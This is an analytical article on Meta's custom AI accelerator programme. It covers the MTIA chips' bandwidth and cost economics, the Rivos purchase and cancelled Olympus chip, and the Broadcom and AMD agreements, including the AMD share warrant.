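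Meta found that 40 MTIA 300 accelerators training a production model with 150 billion parameters spent 3.9 times less time communicating than an equivalent GPU cluster. Training as a whole speeds up much less. If communication took 30 per cent of each step on the GPUs and nothing else changed, each step would be 22 per cent shorter. ServeTheHome reports from Meta's presentation that the MTIA 300 matches GPUs in performance at a competitive cost. This more modest result is probably a better guide to the chip's value.

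The GPU in Meta's comparison may also have been an old one. Bland and colleagues refer to tests against Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. In those tests, the MTIA 300 was faster for large messages and for groups of 16 or more accelerators, but the H100 tended to be faster for small messages. Recommendation training mostly sends large messages. Because language-model inference sends many small ones, Meta had more work to do before it could use the same engines for it.

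### Why memory bandwidth limits language models

A chip has to read a language model's parameters from memory at each step of writing an answer, so the most steps it can take per second is its memory bandwidth divided by the size of those parameters.

This limit can be severe on the MTIA 200. Llama 3 8B, a small language model from Meta, has 8 billion parameters, which take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. At 204.8 gigabytes a second, the MTIA 200 can read them at most 12.8 times a second. Coburn and colleagues found that the chip processed this model's prompts acceptably but generated tokens too slowly for Meta's requirements. They judged the chip unsuitable for the 70-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions.

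A model with 100 billion parameters at one byte each can run at most 62 steps a second on the MTIA 300, 94 on the MTIA 400, about 190 on the MTIA 450 and about 280 on the MTIA 500. With a single user, each step produces one token.

Batching spreads each reading of the parameters over many requests, but at every step the chip also has to read the data it stores for each conversation. If the parameters take up *W* gigabytes, each conversation takes up *c* gigabytes, and the chip has bandwidth *M*, then a batch of *B* requests allows at most

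*M* / (*W* + *Bc*) steps a second, and *B* times as many tokens in total.

The table shows this for the 100-billion-parameter model on an MTIA 400, assuming one gigabyte per conversation. The last column compares the computation needed, at two operations per parameter for each token, with the chip's 8-bit rate of about 6 petaflops.

| Requests in batch | Data read per step | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | Arithmetic capacity used |
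|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 GB | 93 | 93 | 0.3% |
| 32 | 132 GB | 71 | 2,280 | 8% |
| 128 | 228 GB | 41 | 5,280 | 18% |

Processing 128 requests together instead of one raises total output 57-fold, but each user's answer arrives at a little under half the speed. If the conversations took up almost no memory, arithmetic would become the limit at about 320 requests. At one gigabyte per conversation, the memory fills up first. The MTIA 400 has eight stacks of HBM. If each holds 36 gigabytes, a common size, the chip can hold the model and about 190 conversations, and its arithmetic units would still be about 80 per cent idle. For long conversations, extra memory bandwidth and capacity are therefore more useful than extra arithmetic, and Meta is increasing both in the MTIA 500.

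Many recent language models are mixtures of experts, which use only a few of their many sub-networks for each token, so a single request needs only a fraction of the parameters at each step. But requests in a batch use different sub-networks, so the chip has to read most of them as the batch grows, and batching saves less until the batch is large.

The largest models don't fit on one chip, but Meta can split them across a rack of 72 chips, which read their shares of the parameters at the same time. At one byte per parameter, 72 MTIA 400s would take about 1.5 milliseconds to read a model with a trillion parameters. The chips also have to combine their results repeatedly during each step. Bland and colleagues got the time for one such exchange down to just under 6 microseconds on the MTIA 300. At that speed, the exchanges in a model with 100 layers and two exchanges per layer would take 1.2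 milliseconds per step, nearly as long as reading the parameters, and more memory bandwidth would not make the exchanges faster.

In March, Meta expected the MTIA 450 to have much more bandwidth than the leading commercial chips. It will have more than twice as much as Nvidia's Blackwell, but less than Nvidia's Rubin, which was already reaching customers in the summer of 2026. Nvidia lists Rubin's bandwidth at about 22 terabytes a second. The MTIA 500 should exceed that, but not until the end of 2027.

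Meta's chips could still produce tokens more cheaply even without the highest bandwidth. Song said in September that the chips ran AI models more efficiently than the products Nvidia was then shipping. He described the MTIA line as Meta's workhorse for general inference and said it wasn't for services that need extremely fast answers. Companies such as Groq and Cerebras serve that need with chips that keep all their data in SRAM, which is much faster to read than HBM but holds far less.

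### Which jobs run on which chips

MTIA is best established in recommendation inference. By March 2026, Meta had deployed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips, and their large-scale use had been for this job. GPUs still handle models too complex for the MTIA 200 to serve quickly enough. Such models may become more common, because newer recommendation models that resemble language models can need 10 to 100 times as much computing per request. The MTIA 400 can run some of them, and it has special caches for the most frequently used rows of the lookup tables.

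Meta divides recommendation training among at least three suppliers. The MTIA 300 has been in production since March at the latest. However, the October paper *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* compares ten production recommendation models on AMD's MI350X and Nvidia's B200, so GPUs still do much of this training. Meta also trains GEM, its largest advertising model, on GPUs, and in an August post it described its efforts to use more of each GPU's arithmetic capacity (Meta, 2026). The MTIA 300 would be a poor fit for GEM because Meta prioritized memory and networking in the chip, leaving it with comparatively little arithmetic capacity.

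Language-model inference is the main job that Meta plans to move to its own chips. It ran Llama on MTIA chips in tests, but for large models it has needed bought or rented GPUs. The MTIA 450 is the first of its chips designed mainly for this work. *Meta's New AI Chip Is Coming in 2027* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Meta received the first 12 from TSMC on 1 September and that they performed within 2 to 3 per cent of its simulations. Engineers immediately ran Meta's own models on them, as well as models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. These results are a good sign for the design, but laboratory tests of a dozen samples are weak evidence of how well thousands will work together.

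Even if the MTIA 450 works well, Meta will probably run much of its 2027 inference on chips it buys or rents. According to 杨, Song said in September that Meta had committed to deploying more than a gigawatt of its own chips over the next 12 months. One gigawatt is about 7 per cent of the 14 gigawatts that Meta reportedly plans to have in 2027.

Meta trains its large language models on Nvidia's GPUs. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani et al., 2026) describes the Ohio site where Meta trained its Muse models. The site has hundreds of thousands of GPUs on two Nvidia platforms, and Vera Rubin is due there next. While Meta was training Muse Wonder, the newest Muse model, interruptions occurred about once every 47,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop every 28 minutes, while a recommendation job on 128 GPUs would run for about 15 days between interruptions. A new chip with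 even slightly worse reliability would therefore disrupt language-model training much more than recommendation jobs.

The March roadmap treats language-model training as a future use for MTIA. Meta has since cancelled a chip planned for both training and inference, so it will probably need other companies' accelerators for its largest training runs until at least the end of the decade.

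## The record, schedule and cost case of Meta's chip programme

Meta began designing its own AI chips in 2020 and planned to install the first of them widely in 2022. Joshi recounts in *Meta AI Chip Targeted Recommenders* that by then the chip looked less useful than Meta had hoped, and the company decided against using it on a large scale. The chip had done poorly in a small test. Meta instead ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs that year, according to *Meta scraps advanced AI training chip after design roadblocks* (Çıtak, 2026).

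Meta's second attempt went better. Its *Introducing Our Next Generation Infrastructure for AI* (2024) describes a new chip, now called the MTIA 200, that was already helping to run the advertising models on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2025, Meta was testing its first chip for training. Fortune (2025), citing Reuters, described a small deployment that Meta would expand quickly if the test succeeded. The test probably did succeed, because the MTIA 300 trains recommendation models and was in production by March 2026. But Meta may have been working on more than one training chip, because SiliconANGLE reports that it finished designing one in late 2025, months after the other was already being tested.

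### The purchase of Rivos

In September 2025, Bloomberg's *Meta Is Said to Acquire Chips Startup Rivos to Push AI Effort* broke the news that Meta was buying Rivos, a start-up developing its own GPU. The longer version in the Deccan Chronicle cites people familiar with the matter who said Mark Zuckerberg was impatient for faster progress. A Meta spokesperson disputed this and said the chip work was "progressing quickly".

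Rivos, founded by former Apple engineers, had not yet mass-produced a chip. Meta wanted its designs and its engineers, especially those who do physical design, the work of laying out a chip's circuits on the silicon. Meta had been paying partners such as Broadcom to do this. Meta and Rivos did not disclose the price of the deal, but *Meta’s Infrastructure Team Needs A Culture Reset* (Ma, Xie and Martin-Prin, 2026), an article from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, put it at more than $2.5 billion.

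By June 2026, six months after Meta completed its purchase of Rivos, the acquisition was going badly. The Information's *Meta Bought Rivos to Accelerate Its AI Chip Push. It Isn’t Working* draws on interviews with 11 current and former employees. Some Rivos engineers waited about three months for work they considered meaningful. Rivos engineers also argued with Meta's existing chip team over whose technology future chips should use, and employees said these disputes slowed some projects. In May, Meta laid off about 125 of the 450 people who had come from Rivos, including some engineers assigned to a chip that depended on Rivos's technology.

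The employees also blamed Meta's six-monthly performance reviews. These suit software, which a team can write and release within a review period, but a chip takes years. Ma and colleagues make the same complaint and add that Meta's frequent changes of plan put off suppliers, some of which prefer to work on designs for Amazon or Google. In June, *Meta reportedly ends custom chip development work with Samsung* (Farooqui, 2026) relayed Korean reports that Samsung had suspended work on a custom chip at Meta's request. This may have been another change of plan, though the reason for the request was unclear.

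Meta told The Information that its chip programme was executing well and that it had to keep revising its plans as it learned what its AI models needed. The point about revisions is fair, since language models were a minor part of Meta's work when the programme began, but it doesn't explain why Meta bought a company without having work ready for that company's engineers.

### Olympus, the chip for training and inference

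Meta planned to build its next major training chip, Olympus, largely around Rivos's technology and to use it for both training and running its biggest AI models. Its cores would have worked differently from MTIA's. MTIA cores use SIMD, which applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers and requires the programmer or compiler to arrange those numbers to suit. Rivos's technology, like Nvidia's GPUs, used SIMT, in which the programmer writes instructions for a single item and the hardware runs many copies at once. King of Computer Media's *Meta’s dream of self-developed chips has been shattered* (2026) describes SIMT as easier to write training software for but harder to build. Rivos's version was also compatible with software written for Nvidia's GPUs.

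The Information first reported the cancellation of Olympus on 26 or 27 February 2026. GMT8 Press' *Major obstacles encountered in Meta's self-developed chip project* (2026) cites six sources and says Meta made the decision the week before, the same week as the Nvidia announcement. Meta told its infrastructure staff that it would work on a simpler chip instead.

Early accounts blamed the design. Ma and colleagues later wrote that Olympus was too ambitious in its packaging and surrounding system, and that its software was far from ready. 杨 reports that in September Meta's Yee Jiun Song gave cost as a main reason. A chip for both training and inference might cost about 30 per cent more, which Song said Meta could not accept when it was building several gigawatts of capacity.

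A combined chip would cost more because much of what it needed for training would be idle during inference. But Song's explanation is incomplete, because Meta did not have to use Olympus for everything. Bank of America assumes that Meta's custom chips cost about 40 per cent less than bought ones, according to *Meta Can Save $8.5 Billion in 2027* (Duprey, 2026). If a bought GPU costs 100, an inference chip would then cost 60, and a combined chip costing 30 per cent more would cost 78. Meta could have used Olympus only for training, saving 22 per cent on those chips, and a cheaper chip for inference.

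Song's reasoning works better against a plan to use Olympus for both training and inference. If Meta bought GPUs for training and made its own chips for inference, the average cost would be 60 plus 0.4 for each percentage point of computing used for training. This would be cheaper than the combined chip, at 78, as long as training took up less than 45 per cent of the total. Inference grows with the number of users, so Meta could reasonably expect training's share to fall.

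These figures assume that Olympus would have matched a GPU at training models, which many people involved seem to have doubted. So the design problems probably mattered at least as much as the price. Song, who runs Meta's chip work, had good reason to present the cancellation as a matter of cost.

The simpler replacement, Phoebe, is already behind schedule. In June, The Information reported that Meta had delayed sending the finished design to the manufacturer from the first quarter of 2027 to the second, and that the chip could handle only smaller training jobs. Less than six weeks later, Ma and colleagues gave the date as 2028. They also reported that some people at Meta believed Phoebe could eventually be cancelled too, and that Meta was keeping its existing architecture through a chip called the MTIA 600. Meta spent more than $2.5 billion on Rivos partly to get a different architecture,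 but it will not have a chip with that architecture until about 2029, if at all.

### Iris, Arke and Astrid

The inference chips have made steadier progress. Meta announced them by number in March, but reports often use their code names. Song identified the MTIA 450 as Arke and the MTIA 500 as Astrid. Reuters described Iris as one of the four chips announced in March. The MTIA 300 was already in production then, so that leaves the MTIA 400. AI Productivity's *Meta Unveils Four Custom AI Chips* also identifies Iris as the MTIA 400. King of Computer Media mentions a cancelled version of Iris, apparently an earlier training design.

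| Chip | Code name | Status by mid-September 2026 | Planned next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTIA 400 | Iris | Testing complete | Production from September 2026 |
| MTIA 450 | Arke | First 12 samples under test | In data centres in the first half of 2027 |
| MTIA 500 | Astrid | Design about a month from completion | In data centres by the end of 2027 |
| Number unknown | Phoebe | In development | Design to the manufacturer in 2028 |
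| Number unknown | Olympus | Cancelled in February 2026 | None |

Meta told staff in a July memo that it had tested Iris in only six weeks, had found no major problems and planned to start production in September, Paul and colleagues report. The memo is somewhat better evidence than a press release, since Meta had less to gain from exaggerating to its staff. Meta also admitted in the memo that adopting the latest GPUs "has been a heavy lift, and it has cost us time".

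Arke's first samples arrived on 1 September and closely matched Meta's simulations. Song said this showed that the design had no obvious flaws, but that Meta still needed months of debugging and tuning while TSMC increased production. A close match means that the chip works as its designers intended, but they may still have wrongly predicted which models Meta will want to run in 2027. Meta Superintelligence Labs, which builds Meta's language models, is trying to reduce that risk by telling the chip designers what future models will need.

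Arke's schedule is tight. Meta had finished testing Iris in its laboratory by March but did not expect to begin production until September. If Arke also needed six weeks of testing and then six months before production, manufacturing would begin in April 2027. Making and packaging an advanced chip usually takes several months, so few Arkes would be in data centres by the end of June. Meta can meet its date if it places production orders sooner than it did for Iris, or if it counts a small first installation as meeting the date.

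Meta has a little more time for Astrid. Song expected it to finish the design by about mid-October 2026, which would leave more than a year to make samples, test them and begin installing the chip. He said Meta would deploy Astrid more widely than Arke, then concentrate on making later chips faster, possibly with optical links. His dates still fit the plan to launch a chip about every six months.

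Arke's date may have held for even longer. In July 2025, TBPN Digest's *Meta expands AI chip roadmap with new ARC project on TSMC 2nm* (2025) described a chip called ARC, mainly for inference and the later stages of training, with mass production due in the first half of 2027. The similar name and date suggest that ARC was Arke, but TBPN Digest expected MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip company, to help design ARC, and Meta is designing Arke with Broadcom.

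### The Broadcom agreement

Meta and Broadcom announced a larger partnership on 14 April 2026 that runs through 2029 and covers several generations of MTIA. Meta initially committed to more than one gigawatt of its own chips, and Bloomberg's *Meta, Broadcom Deepen Ties on Chips; Tan Departs Meta Board* (2026) reports that the full rollout should be worth billions of dollars. According to The Next Web's *Meta and Broadcom extend their AI chip deal to 2029* (2026), the new chips will be the first custom AI chips made with a 2-nanometre process, the newest generation of chip manufacturing.

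In a statement quoted by Manufacturing Dive, Zuckerberg spoke of "multiple gigawatts over time" after the first gigawatt. Only the first appears to be a commitment. In September, Song said Meta would deploy a gigawatt within 12 months, which is probably the same one. Song expected the pace to increase after that, unless the AI market or demand collapsed.

One gigawatt could still run about 490,000 MTIA 500 chips, or perhaps 400,000 after subtracting the power used by CPUs and switches. Each chip draws 1.7 kilowatts, and the estimate allows an extra fifth for cooling and other losses. The first gigawatt will include Iris and Arke, and any chips that draw less power would raise the number.

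Broadcom's part of the agreement covers chip design, packaging and networking. Its chief executive, Hock Tan, sat on Meta's board when the agreement was made, and the companies said he would leave the board and advise Meta on its chips instead. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but Meta will still take advice on its chip plans from the head of a company that profits from them.

Rivos was supposed to let Meta do without a partner like Broadcom. Its engineers could manage manufacturing and testing directly with the factory, which would save Meta part of what it pays Broadcom. Ma and colleagues estimate that Meta could have built its own team from scratch for perhaps $100 million a year or more. At that rate, the price of Rivos would have funded the team for up to 25 years, although hiring and training it would have taken time. About four months after the purchase closed, Meta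 extended its agreement with Broadcom to 2029, so it evidently didn't expect to manage alone before then.

Meta also depends on TSMC to make the chips and on outside suppliers for the memory in them. Liu (2026), in *Meta, MediaTek, TSMC push AI chips to challenge Google*, lists Qualcomm, Arm and MediaTek alongside Broadcom as companies working with Meta on chips. Industry sources told Liu that Meta's purchases of AI chips for its data centres could soon catch up with Google's or Amazon's. Meta's orders are probably too large for most suppliers to turn away, whatever they think of its changes of plan.

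### When a custom chip saves money

A buyer of GPUs pays the seller's profit on every chip. A company that designs its own avoids that profit but has to pay for the design, whether it makes one chip or a million. The custom chip is cheaper over its life if

*D* / *N* + *U* + *P* < *r* (*G* + *Q*)

Here *D* is the cost of designing the chip and its software, *N* is the number of chips, and *U* is the cost of making each one, including the design partner's fee. *G* is the price of a GPU. *P* is the cost of housing and powering the custom chip, and *Q* is the same cost for the GPU. *r* is the ratio of the useful work the custom chip does to the useful work the GPU does, so a chip that does 80 per cent as much has an *r* of 0.8.

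This example assumes that a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs costs $3.5 million, or about $49,000 per GPU, including its share of the rack's CPUs and switches. It assumes that a custom chip costs 40 per cent less, or about $29,000, and that designing one generation costs $1 billion. Each chip is assumed to need 2 kilowatts of data-centre capacity.

Bank of America's figures imply a cost of about $14.5 billion per gigawatt for everything except chips, or $29,000 for those 2 kilowatts. Five years of electricity at 7 cents a kilowatt-hour adds about $6,000.

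| Cost per chip | Bought GPU | Custom chip, 400,000 made | Custom chip, 50,000 made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase or manufacture | $49,000 | $29,000 | $29,000 |
| Share of design cost | None | $2,500 | $20,000 |
| Housing and electricity | $35,000 | $35,000 | $35,000 |
| Total | $84,000 | $66,500 | $84,000 |

With 50,000 chips, Meta would only break even. With 400,000, about what it needs for its first gigawatt, the design cost hardly matters, and Meta would save 21 per cent. This saving is well below 40 per cent because a cheaper chip that draws the same power as an expensive one needs just as much building and electricity. A chip that does more work per watt saves on both, and the building costs far more than the electricity.

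The saving depends heavily on *r*. If a custom chip did a fifth less work than the GPU, it would cost about as much for the same amount of work, even at a volume of 400,000 chips. Meta has seen larger differences, as with the advertising model that ran poorly on the MTIA 200 before eight months of tuning. GPUs also need tuning, as noted in the July memo, but Nvidia and its other customers do part of it.

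A six-month schedule makes the design cost harder to recover, because Meta's engineers have less time to adopt each chip before the next one arrives. Meta responds by reusing parts of the design as well as the racks. In a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *Meta launches new set of AI chips*, it argues that this keeps development costs down and that the benefits of the chips can cover them. Cancelled chips push the average cost up again. If the cost of Rivos were added to that of the $1 billion chip in the example, the design cost would be $3.5 billion, and Meta would need 175,000 chips to break even.

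Meta's best measured saving, an average of 44 per cent on the models it moved to the MTIA 200, is not a reliable guide to savings on the new chips. The MTIA 200 did not use high-bandwidth memory, but Iris, Arke and Astrid all do, and Meta has to buy that memory, as Nvidia does.

Ma and colleagues describe an expensive mistake Meta made when it customised Nvidia's equipment. Recommendation models use a lot of CPU time and memory, so Meta ordered its GB200 racks with one GPU for each CPU instead of the standard two. They calculate that this raised the total cost by 14 per cent and left the language-model teams with a worse system than Meta's competitors had. Meta bought the standard version of the next generation. A custom chip carries the same risk, but there is no standard version for Meta to switch to if it guesses wrong.

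### The estimate of $8.5 billion saved in 2027

Bank of America estimates that Meta could save about $8.5 billion in 2027 by using its own chips instead of buying them. Duprey reports that the bank expects Meta to deploy 5 to 6 gigawatts of its own capacity that year for about $200 billion. The bank assumes that chips make up 60 per cent of the cost and that custom chips are about 40 per cent cheaper.

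Multiplying these assumptions together gives $48 billion, not $8.5 billion as Duprey writes. Sixty per cent of $200 billion is $120 billion, and 40 per cent of that is $48 billion. Meta would save that much only if every chip it installed were its own. To save $8.5 billion, it would have to replace about $21 billion worth of bought chips, or 18 per cent of the total.

Eighteen per cent of 5 to 6 gigawatts is about one gigawatt, almost exactly the amount of custom chips Meta has committed to. The bank probably assumed that Meta would install that gigawatt in 2027 and buy the rest. If so, the estimate is internally consistent and not especially optimistic about volume.

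The assumed price difference is harder to check. Duprey cites Tan's claim that custom chips outperform GPUs at half the cost, but Tan's company, Broadcom, makes money from custom chips. If Meta's chips were only 20 per cent cheaper than GPUs, the saving would halve to about $4.3 billion. Meta would also lose much of the saving in 2027 if Arke arrived late and it had to buy GPUs to fill the gap. The bank's stated assumptions leave out the cost of designing the chips, so the net saving is probably lower still.

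The estimate could also be too low. Jensen Huang puts the cost of a gigawatt of AI data centre at $50–60 billion, well above the $33–40 billion that the bank's numbers imply. If chips are 60 per cent of Huang's figure too, one gigawatt of custom chips at a 40 per cent discount would save $12–14 billion. But Huang was talking about Nvidia's systems in general, and Meta may pay less.

Even $8.5 billion is only about 4 per cent of the $200 billion. Custom chips might save Meta as much again by improving its bargaining position. Under the bank's assumptions, Meta would still buy about $99 billion of chips from others in 2027, and a 9 per cent discount on those would be worth slightly more than the estimated saving. It is unclear whether Nvidia would give such a discount during a shortage.

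### Whether the Nvidia agreement was a sign of failure

On the day of the Nvidia announcement, SiliconANGLE wrote that the deal raised doubts about Meta's own chips and suggested that their rollout might be late. It cited a Financial Times report on the programme, which TechSpot quotes as describing "technical challenges and rollout delays". According to Çıtak, the analyst Jeff Pu had already said in January that Meta seemed to be cutting back its custom chips and turning to AMD. Meta's cancellation of Olympus in the same week as the announcement appeared to confirm these doubts.

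The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. The earliest date given for Olympus production was the second half of 2027, and Song said Meta had planned it for 2028 or 2029. Meta needed accelerators in 2026, so it would have had to buy many GPUs even if Olympus had been on schedule. Meta's inference chips could not have replaced those GPUs either, because Arke and Astrid were also due in 2027.

The evidence since February mostly goes against the idea that the whole programme was failing. The MTIA 300 was in production by 11 March. Molla recounts in *Meta doubles down on custom inference chips after reportedly scrapping training chip* that Tan told investors that month that reports of trouble with Meta's custom chips were wrong. The Broadcom agreement followed in April, then the test results for Iris and the first samples of Arke. Meta would probably not have committed to a gigawatt of its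 own chips if it were giving up on them.

Most of this evidence comes from Meta or Broadcom, and much of it concerns chips that had not yet run in a data centre. Meta has good production results for recommendation but has not yet shown that its chips can serve large language models at scale. Installing the promised gigawatt by September 2027 would be strong evidence that they can.

The doubts were justified for training large language models. The Information reported in June that Meta was moving away from training its largest models entirely on its own chips, because the gap between its technology and Nvidia's had grown. In April, Meta (2026) described MTIA as a chip for "inference and recommendation at scale" and said it chooses a different accelerator for each job. That policy was sensible, but it was a retreat from what Meta had wanted Olympus to do.

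## The AMD agreement and its share warrant

Meta signed an agreement with AMD on 23 February 2026, a few days after it cancelled Olympus, and the companies announced the agreement the next morning. Meta intends to deploy up to six gigawatts of AMD's Instinct GPUs over several generations of the chips. AMD also gave Meta a warrant, which is a right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at a fixed price of one cent each once Meta and AMD meet certain conditions.

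Meta has to buy only the first of the six gigawatts. AMD's *Form 8-K* (2026), the notice that a US company files after signing an important contract, describes a "binding commitment" for one gigawatt. On AMD's (2026) conference call about the deal, the analyst Mark Lipacis asked whether Meta could opt out of the rest. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, replied that the first gigawatt was committed and described the whole as a five-year strategic agreement. Meta can also have other companies buy the GPUs on its behalf, so some may end up in rented data centres, as with Nvidia's.

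One gigawatt would power about 300,000 of these GPUs, if a rack of 72 draws 200 kilowatts and the site needs another 20% for cooling and electrical losses. The new agreement amends a May 2023 contract, under which Meta had already installed hundreds of megawatts of AMD's earlier MI300 and MI350 GPUs.

### The customised MI450 and the Helios rack

The first gigawatt will use a version of AMD's MI450 GPU made for Meta. AMD builds the MI450 from chiplets, so it can change the mix of computing, memory and networking without designing a new chip. Su said the companies adapted the chip, board and system to Meta's highest-volume workloads. AMD's finance chief, Jean Hu, said the custom version needs no extra tape-out, the costly step of sending a new design to the factory. The custom version must therefore consist largely of silicon that AMD was making anyway. AMD did not say which parts differ.

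This gives Meta some of the benefits of a custom chip without most of the design cost. Hu called AMD's additional operating expense "quite minimal", and Su said that at least 95 per cent of the software work would carry over to AMD's other GPUs. But Meta still pays AMD a profit on every chip, which it doesn't do with MTIA.

Meta wants the GPUs mainly for inference. In AMD's (2026) announcement, Mark Zuckerberg spoke of "efficient inference compute" and called the deal a step towards diversifying Meta's supply. The analyst Jon Peddie, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Inside Meta and AMD's $100 billion deal* (2026), expected AMD to become a major supplier for particular inference jobs, such as generating stickers and editing images, and Nvidia to keep the training work.

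The standard MI450 suits that role. SiliconANGLE's *AMD shares jump 8% on $100B+ AI chip deal with Meta* (2026) lists 432 gigabytes of HBM and a bandwidth of 19.6 terabits a second, which is almost certainly a mistake for terabytes. At 19.6 terabytes a second, the chip could read a model with 100 billion one-byte parameters 196 times a second. The remaining memory could hold about 330 conversations of one gigabyte each.

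The MTIA 450 can do about 190 readings a second and is also meant for language-model inference, so Meta has arranged to get very similar capacity from AMD and its own chip programme. AMD's chip was due first, by the end of 2026, and the MTIA 450 was due in the first half of 2027. The AMD GPUs can do the MTIA 450's work if Meta's chip is late or performs worse than expected, but Meta will have less need of one of the two if both arrive on time.

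AMD sells the MI450 in a rack system called Helios. *AMD苏姿丰：预计Helios机柜的交付将在四季度放量* (杨, 2026) lists 72 GPUs and 18 of AMD's Venice CPUs in each rack. The rack is twice the usual width, which makes it easier to service, and its chips are liquid-cooled. Meta helped design Helios, which AMD says is built on Meta's specification for wide racks. AMD presented the system in 2025, months before it gave Meta the warrant.

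### How the warrant works

Meta has to get through three sets of conditions before it can have all the shares.

The first concerns purchases. The warrant is divided into tranches, and Meta earns the first tranche when AMD has shipped one gigawatt of GPUs. Meta earns later tranches as purchases grow, and the last only if it buys all six gigawatts. Purchases by other companies count if the GPUs are solely for Meta's use.

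A tranche vests, meaning that Meta has earned it, only when Meta's purchases and AMD's share price have both reached the targets set for that tranche. The share-price target rises to $600 for the last one, so if Meta bought six gigawatts but AMD's shares never reached that price, Meta would not get the final tranche.

Even then, Meta cannot take the shares until it has met further technical and commercial conditions. In the public copy of AMD's *Warrant to Purchase Shares of Common Stock* (2026), AMD blacked out the schedules that contain these conditions, along with the size of each tranche and the share prices below $600.

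Once a tranche has cleared all three, Meta can pay one cent a share, or $1.6 million for all 160 million. It can also pay by giving up a few of the shares. The number it then receives is

*X* = *Y* (*A* − *B*) / *A*

where *Y* is the number of shares it is claiming, *A* is the market price and *B* is the one-cent price. At $600 a share, Meta would give up 2,667 of its 160 million shares and receive the other 159,997,333. It may need antitrust clearance before AMD can issue them. Until it holds the shares it has no vote, and once it does it can sell them on the open market whenever it likes, within the limits of securities law.

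The warrant expires on 23 February 2031. Meta loses any tranche that has not vested or met the secret conditions by then, or by an earlier date if AMD ends the purchase contract because Meta has broken it. The deadline is extended automatically by 180 days only for shares that Meta has fully earned and irrevocably committed to buy, and that await only a regulator's approval.

### What the purchases and the shares are worth

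At $600 a share, the whole warrant is worth $96 billion. Reports of what Meta would pay for the GPUs fall on both sides of that figure. Fintool reports up to $60 billion over five years. SiliconANGLE cites a Wall Street Journal report that the total could exceed $100 billion, and Chapman (2026), in *Meta signs AI chips deal that could go up to $100 billion*, gives the same figure without naming a source. *Story Stocks*, from the market-news service Briefing.com, gives a range of $60 billion to $100 billion.

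The reports differ because AMD gave no total. Su's "double digit billions" of dollars in GPU revenue per gigawatt implies at least $60 billion for all six gigawatts, a minimum that Fintool mistakenly gives as a maximum. A total above $100 billion requires at least $16.7 billion per gigawatt, which fits Hu's phrase "significant double digit billions" better than $10 billion does. It is also closer to Bank of America's assumptions for Meta's 2027 spending, which imply $20–24 billion of chips per gigawatt. Some reports may also include CPUs and networking equipment, which Su's figure seems to leave out.

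The higher total is more likely if Meta buys everything, but the part it must buy is worth only about $10–17 billion by the same two estimates.

The value of the shares has changed much more than estimates of the purchase. AMD's shares were at about $196 before the announcement, judging by Fintool's report of a 9 per cent rise to $214. Scott (2026), in *AMD (NASDAQ: AMD) Warrants Could Hand OpenAI And Meta $145 Billion*, values the warrant at $72.6 billion on 24 November, which implies a share price of about $454. The table assumes six equal tranches, one per gigawatt, because the real sizes are secret.

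| AMD share price | Value of all 160 million shares | Value of one-sixth | All shares, compared with $60 billion of purchases | All shares, compared with $100 billion of purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $196 (before the announcement) | $31 billion | $5.2 billion | 52% | 31% |
| $454 (24 November 2026) | $73 billion | $12.1 billion | 121% | 73% |
| $600 (final threshold) | $96 billion | $16.0 billion | 160% | 96% |

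At AMD's November share price, the first tranche would be worth $12.1 billion to Meta, against a purchase of perhaps $10–17 billion. Meta could in effect get the GPUs for free, or for about a quarter of their price. If AMD made the early tranches smaller than the later ones, Meta would save less on the first gigawatt, by about $4.5 billion for every 10 million fewer shares at that price.

Scott's $72.6 billion overstates what Meta could have received in November, even if it had already bought all six gigawatts, because the last tranche cannot vest while AMD's share price is below $600. In February, the shares would have had to triple to reach that price, but they have since come much closer. EconoTimes' *AMD Reports Record $13.38 Billion Quarter as Options Trade Nears Expiry* (2026) gives a closing price of $504.80 on 30 October after a one-day fall of 10.88 per cent, which implies a close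 of about $566 the day before. The purchase condition may now be harder to meet than the share-price condition.

### Who pays for the shares

AMD's other shareholders bear the cost, because AMD creates new shares and receives almost nothing for them. AMD had about 1,632 million shares in mid-2026. If it issued 160 million more, Meta would own 8.9 per cent of the enlarged company. The reported figure of 10 per cent is based on the number of shares before the issue. Someone who owned 1 per cent of AMD beforehand would own 0.91 per cent afterwards.

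If AMD's shares trade at $600 after Meta has received all of its warrant shares, the company will be worth $1,075 billion. At the same company value without the new shares, each old share would be worth $659. The old shareholders would therefore have given up $59 a share, or $96 billion in total, which is what Meta would have gained. Their shares would still be worth about three times the $196 they were worth before the deal. It is hard to tell how much of that rise to credit to Meta's orders. AMD might have reached much the same value by selling its GPUs to other customers, in which case the shareholders would have paid Meta for growth they could have had anyway.

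OpenAI has a warrant for the same number of shares. If both customers received all their shares, they would together own about a sixth of AMD, as Colliander (2026) also reports in *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar*.

AMD recorded its first charge for the two warrants, a non-cash $1,097 million, in the third quarter of 2026, when deliveries under the agreements began. International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026) lists this as 66 cents a share among the items that separate AMD's official earnings from its adjusted earnings, so the adjusted $2.09 a share that AMD reported leaves the charge out. In February, Hu predicted that the Meta deal would raise adjusted earnings per share, which is easier to achieve when that measure omits the cost of the warrant. AMD (2026) also planned in its June accounts to treat the warrants as liabilities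 at first. A company normally has to revalue such liabilities when its share price moves, so later charges could be much larger.

### A discount or a payment for Meta's help

On the February call, Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked why AMD had to give up 10 per cent of its equity if its product was so good. He put the value of the shares at roughly $30 billion and AMD's net income from the deal at $30–35 billion, which made it "an even swap". Su answered that Meta was working closely with AMD on hardware, software and future products, and that this would improve everything AMD sells. She added that large deployments would help AMD's software mature.

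Meta's help is probably valuable. Meta contributed to Helios, which AMD now sells to Meta's competitors, and it runs AI at a scale few companies can match. According to ABI Research, the agreement also gives Meta more influence over AMD's future products, which could make those products better for other large buyers.

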